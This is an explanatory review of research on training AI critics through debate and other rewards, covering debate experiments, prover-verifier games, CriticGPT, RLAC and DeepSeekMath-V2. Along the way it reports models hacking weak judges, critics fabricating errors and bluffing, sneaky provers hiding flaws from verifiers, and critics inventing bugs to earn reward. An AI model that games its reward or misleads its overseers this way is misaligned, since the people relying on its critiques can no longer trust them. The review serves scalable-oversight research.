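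At first the generator gave wrong answers as instructed, but often clumsily. One problem asks for the smallest n such that n and its second to eighth roots, each rounded down, are all different. The generator showed that five candidate patterns all failed, then gave 1,024 as the answer without explanation. The judge at one point wrote that 1,024 was the known answer to this competition problem, but then recalculated and found that the seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2. In other solutions the generator wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer.

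By the end of training, the generator ignored the instruction and solved the problems about as well as with the ordinary prompt, whether or not it had an opponent. In the single-player version with the weakened judge, this took about 20% of the training steps, after which the generator began to hack the judge there as well. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win votes than defending a deliberate error.

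With the weakened judge, by contrast, the critic fabricated arithmetic errors and often bluffed despite its instructions, and training did not correct this. The reward discourages only one of the two behaviors the instructions forbid, because the critic loses votes by defending a wrong solution but can win some by inventing a flaw in a correct one.

The judge gave worse verdicts with this critic, but the generator's peak accuracy was about the same as in debates without misleading instructions. In the concurrent experiment, answers also improved alongside spurious critiques. A rise in generator accuracy is therefore little evidence that the critiques are trustworthy.

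The test covers only a model that follows an instruction to mislead. A model that had learned deceptive aims in earlier training might not abandon them as readily, and Kenton and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Draws, frozen critics and other variants

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues also allowed debates to end in a draw, which could in principle give the critic an alternative to attacking a correct solution. These runs did no better than the single-player baseline, and some did worse. The paper gives no details of how a draw affected the rewards, so it is hard to tell whether the poor results came from allowing draws at all or from how they were implemented.

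Runs that used a separate critic model without training it were equally disappointing, and the researchers conclude that training the critic together with the generator is essential. Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments appear to show the opposite. An ordinary critic was enough, and selecting stronger critiques had no significant effect on average.

The two findings may be compatible. In the best-of-N experiments, the generator could choose only among solutions it had already written, but in training it could keep adapting to a critic that never changed. Arcadia Alignment suggests that stronger critics might help once the generator learns to exploit a fixed one. But the DeepMind runs with frozen critics were preliminary, and those critics came from an external interface rather than from the model in training. They may have failed because they were worse critics from the start. A cleaner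 comparison would freeze a copy of the training model partway through as the critic, then continue training only the generator.

Two changes to the single-player version also failed. In the first, the judge saw two solutions and chose the better one. The researchers hoped that a correct solution would help expose a wrong one next to it, but the generator hacked this judge even faster, because the judge often preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. In the second, the generator wrote its solution in short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in the baseline. Making the steps easy to inspect didn't help when no opponent pointed to the faulty one, though the format may also have taken effort away from the mathematics.

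### Telling right from wrong and convincing the judge

A side experiment comes closest to testing the gap between detecting a flaw and stating it. The critic's reward had stopped rising early in the main runs, and Kenton and colleagues wanted to know whether the model was capable of more. They kept the generator fixed, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the solutions, and trained only the critic, this time with the answer key. They tried two rewards:

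- To train a classifier, they rewarded the critic when its own assessment of the solution, for or against, matched the key.
- To train a persuader, they rewarded the critic when the judge's verdict matched the key after reading what the critic wrote.

The persuader earned reward by defending correct answers and refuting wrong ones, so it had no reason to attack a correct solution. This gave it an incentive to lead the judge to the truth, which the ordinary debate reward does not guarantee.

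The classifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well on new problems. The persuader's reward also rose, but slowly. So a model with the latent ability to detect wrong answers had trouble learning to convey that information to a judge, even though the reward favoured the truth. This resembles the gap Saunders and colleagues measured in 2022 without such an incentive, but the measurements differ because the rewards are on different scales and the persuader has to overcome the judge's limitations as well as its own.

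Kenton and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The judge's votes may change too little in response to critiques, or they may be too noisy to learn from. If the judge gives the same votes whatever the critic writes, all critiques of a solution earn the same reward, so training can't favor the better ones. If each vote is equally likely to be right or wrong, the share of correct votes among eight has a standard deviation of about 0.18. A critique that raises the chance of a correct vote by five percentage points adds only 0.05 to the expected share, so it takes many samples to show that it is better. The classifier's reward doesn't depend on the judge, so it has neither problem.

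The judge's instructions may have made it harder to persuade. In the main debates, the judge was warned that the critic had been told to find flaws even in correct solutions, which was untrue of the honest-broker critic. If the judge was given the same warning about the persuader, it had a reason to discount the persuader's true objections.

The critic may also have often known that an answer was wrong without knowing why. The simplest way to classify a solution is to solve the problem and compare the final answers. A critic that gets 704 for the letters problem can confidently reject 128 without reading the argument for it. To convince a judge, it also has to find the assumption about letter 9, or prove its own answer in 150 words. Better classification alone does not remove this difficulty, which is a small-scale version of the obfuscated arguments problem that Barnes and Christiano described.

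The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers did not examine what either critic wrote. A first step would be to check the persuader's critiques against known errors. If the critiques named the right errors and the judge ignored them, the model could already state what it detected and would need a better judge. If the critiques were vague or false, the model would still have to learn to find and describe the flaw.

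In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, success required a critic that classifies better than the judge and a judge that checks the critic's claims. The classifier result suggests that training can help produce such a critic. If the judge is frozen, training the critic can affect whether the judge checks its claims only by making them easier to check.

### When only the final answer counts

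The DeepMind judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. This made its verdicts easy to compare with the answer key but weakened the reward for naming a flaw in the reasoning. Suppose, for illustration, that 75% of all solutions have the right answer, as do 60% of those with a real gap in the argument. A judge that believes the critic about the gap should still rule the answer correct, because it is more likely right than wrong, so the critic earns few votes for a true and useful criticism.

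The judge needs to know the right answer. Kenton and colleagues point out that after spotting a flaw, the judge or critic may have to work out that answer independently, since neither can rely on the generator's. This is much harder than confirming that one step is false, so debate loses part of the advantage it has in theory, where a single faulty step is enough to decide the outcome.

The cubic example avoided this difficulty because the error showed that the generator's minimum was unattainable, and therefore wrong. The critic's instructions called for a single error that changed the outcome, which excluded real errors in steps that the answer did not depend on.

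The judge did not always decide by the final answer either. It found complaints about skipped steps convincing, so a critic could sometimes win votes against a correct answer by accurately pointing out a skipped step. Its instructions also required it to reject any solution that cited an advanced theorem without proof. A judge that followed this rule would reject some solutions whose final answers matched the answer key, and the researchers' measurements would count these rejections as mistakes.

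If the judge graded the whole argument, the critic would have more reason to report gaps in the reasoning that don't change the answer, but it could mislead the judge about the reasoning as easily as about the answer. To reward only real flaws, training would need some way other than the judge's vote to confirm that a flaw exists.

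## Critics trained outside debate and what their reward checks

Researchers have also trained critics outside debate and rewarded them for something more definite than persuading a judge. The reward may be for a correct verdict on the answer, for feedback that leads to a better answer, or for naming a flaw that a person, a program or another model then confirms.

An example with a flawed proof shows what each reward encourages. A generator has to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even. It writes each number as 2k + 1 and adds them to get 4k + 2 = 2(2k + 1), which is even. The theorem is true, but the proof uses the same k for both numbers, so it only covers pairs of equal numbers, such as 3 + 3, and not pairs like 3 + 5. The table gives the critic's reward for four possible reviews, all of which reject the proof. The revision column gives invented figures for how often the generator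 writes a correct proof after reading each review.

| Critic's review | Reward for a correct verdict | Reward for a better revision | Reward for a confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same k stands for both numbers | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Write the numbers as 2k + 1 and 2m + 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| The proof is not rigorous enough | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 4k + 2 is odd when k is odd | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |

A reward for verdicts gives the critic no reason to prefer the true statement to the false one. A reward for revisions scores the true statement well above the vague and false reviews, but the critic earns slightly more by dictating the repair without explaining the flaw. Only the reward for a confirmed flaw favors the true statement over all the alternatives.

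### Rewards for a correct verdict

A critic rewarded for its verdicts doesn't have to write anything. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a critic that outputs only a number. They wanted to keep a model's solutions easy to check. When they trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

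The critic in their game, called the verifier, is usually much smaller than the generator. In one of the main runs, it had a thousandth of the generator's pretraining compute. The generator plays one of two roles, depending on its instructions. As the helpful prover, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. As the sneaky prover, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Each round of training has two phases:

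1. A new verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong, to give the correct one the higher score. The solutions come from the original generator and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. A new generator trains against this verifier by reinforcement learning, with its role picked at random for each problem.

Only the collection of solutions carries over to the next round, so each verifier sees the tricks that fooled the ones before it. The generator's reward depends on how far a solution scores above its group's average. A wrong solution that scores 1.2 above average earns 1.2 for the sneaky prover and −1.2 for the helpful one. Any solution at or below the average earns −1 in either role. The helpful prover therefore loses less with a wrong solution that scores slightly above average than with a correct one that scores below it. Kirchner and colleagues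 accepted this because training worked less well with a reward that put correctness first. They suspect that under that reward the two roles developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

The verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack them. After the initial round, none of these provers found a weakness in a verifier with a hundredth of the generator's compute within 8,000 steps. Verifiers with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round four. But a verifier as large as the generator did not become more robust from round to round, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

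By the last round of training, human contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the original model's, even though the helpful prover solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a shortfall that the researchers call a legibility tax. Contractors also seemed to get worse at recognising the sneaky prover's wrong solutions, but that finding comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

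The game trains the verifier to detect errors, but it rewards neither role for explaining them. Given the odd-number proof, a good verifier would return a low score, and the reader would still have to find the repeated k. The sneaky prover has an incentive to conceal its errors. The method may still help train critics that write out the flaws they find. By the later rounds, a sneaky solution was often sound except for one error, such as an equation that mistranslated a sentence of the problem. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using these solutions as practice material. The answer key shows that each solution is wrong, but it doesn't show where the error is.

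### Rewards for a better revision

In *Critique-RL*, a critic must write out its feedback because a generator uses it to revise an answer. The generator answers a mathematics problem, and the critic judges the steps and the final answer and suggests changes. The generator then tries again, and a program compares the new answer with the answer key. Training updates only the critic's weights.

The obvious reward for the critic is 1 if the revised answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A second version subtracted the correctness of the original answer from that reward. In a third, repairing a wrong answer earned 1, keeping a correct one earned 0.2, and any wrong revised answer earned 0.

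None of these rewards produced a good critic. The first two made the critic conservative, so it spoiled fewer correct answers but repaired few wrong ones. Their similar results are unsurprising, since subtracting the original answer's correctness doesn't change which of two critiques of that answer earns the higher reward. The third made the critic aggressive, so it repaired more wrong answers but put more correct ones at risk.

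An unsure critic's incentives help explain the difference. Suppose the critic can approve an answer, which leaves it unchanged, or ask for changes, which fix a wrong answer 30% of the time and spoil a correct one 50% of the time (the figures are invented). Under the obvious reward, which is 1 whenever the final answer is correct, asking for changes is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 62.5% likely to be wrong. If the reward for keeping a correct answer correct drops to 0.2, and the reward for fixing a wrong one stays at 1, the threshold falls to 25%.

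None of the critics learned to tell correct answers from wrong ones reliably, though doing so would have earned them more under any of these rewards. Each got better at recognising one kind of answer and worse at recognising the other. The researchers suggest that the rewards don't measure detection because they depend on the generator's response. A critic gets no reward for a correct diagnosis if the generator fails to fix the answer, and full reward for a mistaken one if the generator happens to recover.

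The solution trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic receives a reward of 1 when its verdict on the original answer matches the answer key. In the second, it receives 1 for a correct revision and 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for diverging from the first-stage critic. The table shows results on the MATH problems for a generator and critic built from Qwen2.5-3B. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards only the revision.

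| Critic | Revised answers correct | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | not applicable |
| Trained on example critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Stage one only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Stage two only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Training on verdicts alone improved the critic's verdicts by 12 points over imitation but improved the revised answers by less than two. Better detection did not automatically produce useful feedback, and Saunders and colleagues similarly found that a model's ability to detect flaws could differ from its ability to critique them. Training on stage two alone did nearly as well as training on both stages, so including a reward for verdicts seems to matter more than training on it first.

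For the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the paper reports an average gain of 9.02 points over using no critic, across three sets of problems. The average gain over CTRL is 3.9 points, with a gain of only 0.8 on one of the three sets.

Both stages need an answer key. None of the five performance measures tests whether the errors the critic names are real. In the odd-number example, a critic could earn the full reward by rejecting the proof and supplying the version with k and m.

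Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tried to close this loophole for creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key. They point out that a generator may improve its text without following the feedback, and that good feedback may fail because the generator can't carry it out. In their method, a larger model reads the instruction, the first draft, the critique and the revision. It rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the generator acted on it, whether that aspect improved, and whether the revision still follows the instruction. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, called TAIScore, which is the critic's reward. The critic writes four critiques of each draft during training.

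The researchers tested the critics by having one generator, Qwen3-8B, revise the same drafts with different kinds of feedback. They scored the writing on the WritingBench benchmark, where the drafts averaged 72.33 before revision.

| Feedback | Gain after revision |
|---|---|
| None, just a second attempt | 0.97 |
| A TAIScore critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| Critic that earned reward for how good its critique looked | 1.90 |
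| Critic that earned reward for the better revision | 2.11 |
| Critic trained with TAIScore | 2.78 |

A second attempt without a critique would have produced about a third of the best gain. A reward based on revisions also credits the critic with that third. The mismatched critiques led to worse results than no critique, so the content of the feedback mattered.

Kim and colleagues then trained the generator on the successful revisions, which raised its score to 75.96, or to 76.72 when they alternated between training the critic and the generator. With critiques from the critic rewarded only for better revisions, the generator reached 75.63, which is 0.33 points below 75.96. That difference is small, and the reported uncertainty covers repeated sampling from one trained model, not repeated training. Human raters preferred the output of the generator trained with TAIScore to the original model's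 on 42 of 50 prompts, with five ties.

The reward still relies on the opinion of the judge, gpt-oss-120B, about whether a weakness is real. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the same best critique out of four for 89.5% of 200 prompts, so the reward is unlikely to reflect one model's quirks. However, two models can still agree on a weakness that a careful reader would dismiss.

TAIScore also gives the critic an incentive to leave out some flaws. If the generator can't fix a serious problem, a critique that names it will tend to score lower than one that names a smaller, fixable problem. A critic trained for the weaker Llama-3.2-3B improved Qwen3-8B by 2.29 points, while one trained for Qwen3-8B itself improved it by 3.63, which is consistent with critics adapting to their generator. Such adaptation makes sense when the aim is a better text, but a person who wants to know the worst flaw in a report might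 prefer a critic that also mentions what the generator can't fix.

### Rewards for a confirmed flaw

CriticGPT learned to review code from people who knew in advance where a bug was. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how OpenAI trained it:

1. Contractors edited subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as they would in a code review. OpenAI asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts.
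2. The same contractors compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated whether each one named the planted bug, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall.
3. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to raise the predicted rating.

During reinforcement learning, the critic's reward is a prediction of what an informed rater would think, and nobody confirms each flaw. Having a description of a planted bug made the ratings more reliable, in that two contractors agreed more often about which critique was better. Critics trained only on comparisons of unaltered code did far worse.

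Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time when the code contained bugs that ChatGPT had introduced naturally. CriticGPT also caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did, although they had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues estimate that a critic without CriticGPT's training would need about 30 times the pretraining compute to catch as many planted bugs.

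The critic also reports bugs that don't exist, and it does so more often when it catches more real ones, because a review with many comments is more likely to include both. In one published example, a function meant to open files only inside the folder "/safedir" checks whether the path starts with those characters. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass. In the same review, it warned that opening the file in read-only mode could create unintended vulnerabilities, which overstates the problem.

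A search procedure lets its users choose a balance. It forces the critic to quote further passages and comment on them, then keeps the critique with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × number of comments.

Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. If each comment adds λ = 0.1 to the score, the short critique ranks higher, at 1.2 to 0.9, but with λ = 0.3 the long one does, at 1.9 to 1.6. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance is best for training. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and left in fewer invented bugs and nitpicks, though still more than contractors working unaided.

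A critic learns to state the flaws that its raters know how to confirm. Without the search procedure, training on planted bugs also taught this critic to omit many kinds of error that were rare among those bugs, and it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT on ChatGPT's own bugs.

OpenAI also ran the critic over ChatGPT training data that a human reviewer had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a second reviewer who could see the critique judged the answer substantially worse than its rating in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without critiques marked down 6% of "flawless" answers as severely. The critic helped people find overlooked problems, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

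In another test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard competition problem was correct, and the critic's critiques did not significantly help them. The critic had one attempt to find the bug, whereas ChatGPT had needed many attempts to find a correct solution to such problems.

The discrimination-critique gap looked different in McAleese and colleagues' study than it had in 2022. They trained separate classifiers to tell whether code contained a planted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the bug about 54% of the time. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a classifier doesn't bring out everything a model can detect. Because critics can name bugs that the classifier misses, the classifier's performance is a poor upper limit on what critics could say, so the researchers left measuring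 the gap to later work.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLAC*, confirm flaws during the training itself. They start from tasks in which an answer has to meet a great many requirements, such as a biography in which every fact should be true or a program that should handle every input. Checking them all is expensive or impossible. But an answer meets every requirement exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so it's enough to check that one, provided someone can find it. This is the critic's job:

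max over generators, min over critics, of E[R(s, a, c)]

Here s is the task, a is the generator's answer, c is the requirement the critic names, and E is the average. An external validator determines R, which is 1 if the answer meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The generator earns 1 if the answer passes, the critic earns 1 if it fails, and the other earns 0. For the odd-number proof, the critic could name the requirement that the argument cover 3 and 5. A validator would find that k has to be 1 for 3 and 2 for 5.

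In the biography experiments, the generator wrote ten versions for each person and the critic named four suspicious facts in each version. The validator checked whether each fact was in the text and whether Wikipedia supported it. When Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. An earlier method that checks every fact reached 86.7% but used 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for *RLAC*. The evaluation covered 50 people and used the same fact-checker that had supplied the reward, so any systematic mistakes it makes would inflate the result.

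On programming tasks, the critic proposes a test case, and running the program shows whether it passes. *RLAC* raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average score across several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, slightly above the 55.9 the model reached with ordinary reinforcement learning on test results. *RLAC* ran 192,000 tests during training, compared with 7.86 million for ordinary reinforcement learning. Much of that reduction comes from training on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000, but *RLAC* also ran fewer tests per problem, 96 instead of roughly 360.

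By the sixteenth round of the biography training, about 60% of the critic's accusations were false. It had to name a suspicious fact in every biography, even though a well-trained generator made fewer errors. The false accusations did little harm because the validator rejected them, which a judge who relied on the critic could not have done.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows how a reward for verdicts can be changed into one for stated flaws. The critic, called a verifier, reads a proof, summarises any issues and gives a score: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. At first, the critic's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its own score and s is a mathematician's. The researchers noticed that a critic could earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the issues.

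They therefore asked mathematicians to rate the critic's analyses as well. The ratings covered whether the issues exist and whether they justify the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these ratings, and the critic's new reward was the product

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

The first factor checks the layout, the second is the old reward, and the third is the meta-verifier's rating. Suppose a mathematician gives the odd-number proof a score of 0. A critic that also gives 0 but claims that 4k + 2 can be odd earned 1 under the old reward. If the meta-verifier identifies the claim as false, the critic now earns 0. A critic that points out the repeated k still earns 1.

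The meta-verifier's average rating of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's scores remained as accurate as before. But the critic had trained to raise this rating, so some of the improvement may come from learning what the meta-verifier rates highly. Neither condition in the ratings requires a complete list of flaws, so a critic that finds one fatal error can justify a score of 0 and leave the other flaws unmentioned.

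Shao and colleagues also rewarded the generator for stating the flaws in its own proofs. Before this, when asked to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the critic could easily find errors. Now 76% of the reward depends on the proof's score and 24% on the quality of the self-assessment. If a proof deserves 0 and the generator claims full marks, it earns nothing. If it scores the proof 0 and accurately describes the error, it earns 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1, so the generator does best by finding and fixing its errors before it finishes.

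The team's expert graders judged that the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers report, without giving a count, that when the model didn't fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real flaws in its own proof. A reward for stating flaws should produce this behaviour, and the generator learned it without an opponent that gained from exposing its flaws.

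### Which critics have an opponent

Only one of these methods puts the critic and the generator in a zero-sum game, which makes it adversarial in the strict sense.

| Method | Basis of the critic's reward | Source of the check | Critic gains what generator loses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | scores that rank correct solutions above wrong ones | answer key | no |
| *Critique-RL* | correct verdict and correct revision | answer key | no |
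| Kim and colleagues | weakness named, acted on and improved | larger model | no |
| McAleese and colleagues | predicted rating of the critique | contractors who knew the planted bug | no |
| *RLAC* | requirement that the answer fails | fact-checker or test run | yes |
| Shao and colleagues | correct score and real issues | mathematicians, then models | no |

The sneaky prover and the verifier in the prover-verifier game have opposing aims, although their rewards don't add up to a constant. But the sneaky prover hides flaws instead of exposing them. The contractors who looked for bugs that CriticGPT would miss were, in a sense, its opponents. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the generator and critic make each other's task harder from one round to the next, but the critic loses reward if it gives a sound proof a low score.

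Wu and colleagues tested the effect of continuing to train the critic by freezing it while the generator kept learning. On programming tasks, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. On the biographies, with Qwen3-4B as the generator, training with the frozen critic gave a slightly higher share of correct facts, 82.5% against 81.7%, but only because the generator wrote less, with about 18 correct facts per biography instead of 22. A critic that keeps learning therefore seems to prevent the generator from settling into ways of avoiding criticism. The effect on the finished programs was small. On the HumanEval benchmark, the generator solved 93.3% of problems with the trained critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems out of 164.

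### What it costs to confirm a flaw

Running a program on one more input or looking up a birth date takes little effort, but most of the tasks for which people want debate have no such easy check. If a critic says that a contract leaves one party exposed, or that a research report overlooks a better explanation, an expert has to think about whether the critic is right.

Planting flaws moves this effort to an earlier stage. A contractor who has just inserted a bug can quickly tell whether a critique names it. Knowing the planted bug doesn't help the contractor check the critic's other claims, which may concern an unfamiliar library or a rare input. McAleese and colleagues planted bugs partly because such obscure claims are hard to check. Planted bugs also differ from a model's natural mistakes, and CriticGPT overlooked some natural mistakes as a result.

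Shao and colleagues replaced most of the expert labour with computation. They found that checking a stated issue is easier than finding one, and used this to label new proofs automatically. The critic writes n analyses of a proof, and the model checks each analysis that reports an issue m times. An analysis is confirmed if most of its checks support it. If at least k of the analyses that give the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no reported issue is confirmed, the proof gets full marks. Unclear cases are sent to an expert or dropped from the data. With n = 16, m = 8 and half the analyses reporting issues (invented numbers), one label takes 16 runs of the model to write the analyses and 8 × 8 = 64 to check them, or 80 in total. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labels. The researchers say that the labels agreed well with expert judgement,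 but the procedure depends on models that had first learned from mathematicians' ratings.

A poor validator can be worse than none. When Wu and colleagues replaced the fact-checker's results with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%. Even a small error rate matters more as the generator improves, because fewer of the critic's accusations are true. Suppose a validator correctly judges whether a named flaw exists 90% of the time. If 40% of the critic's accusations are true, as in the later biography training, 86% of the flaws the validator confirms are real. If only 5% of the accusations are true, that figure drops to 32%, and most of the critic's reward comes from flaws that do not exist.
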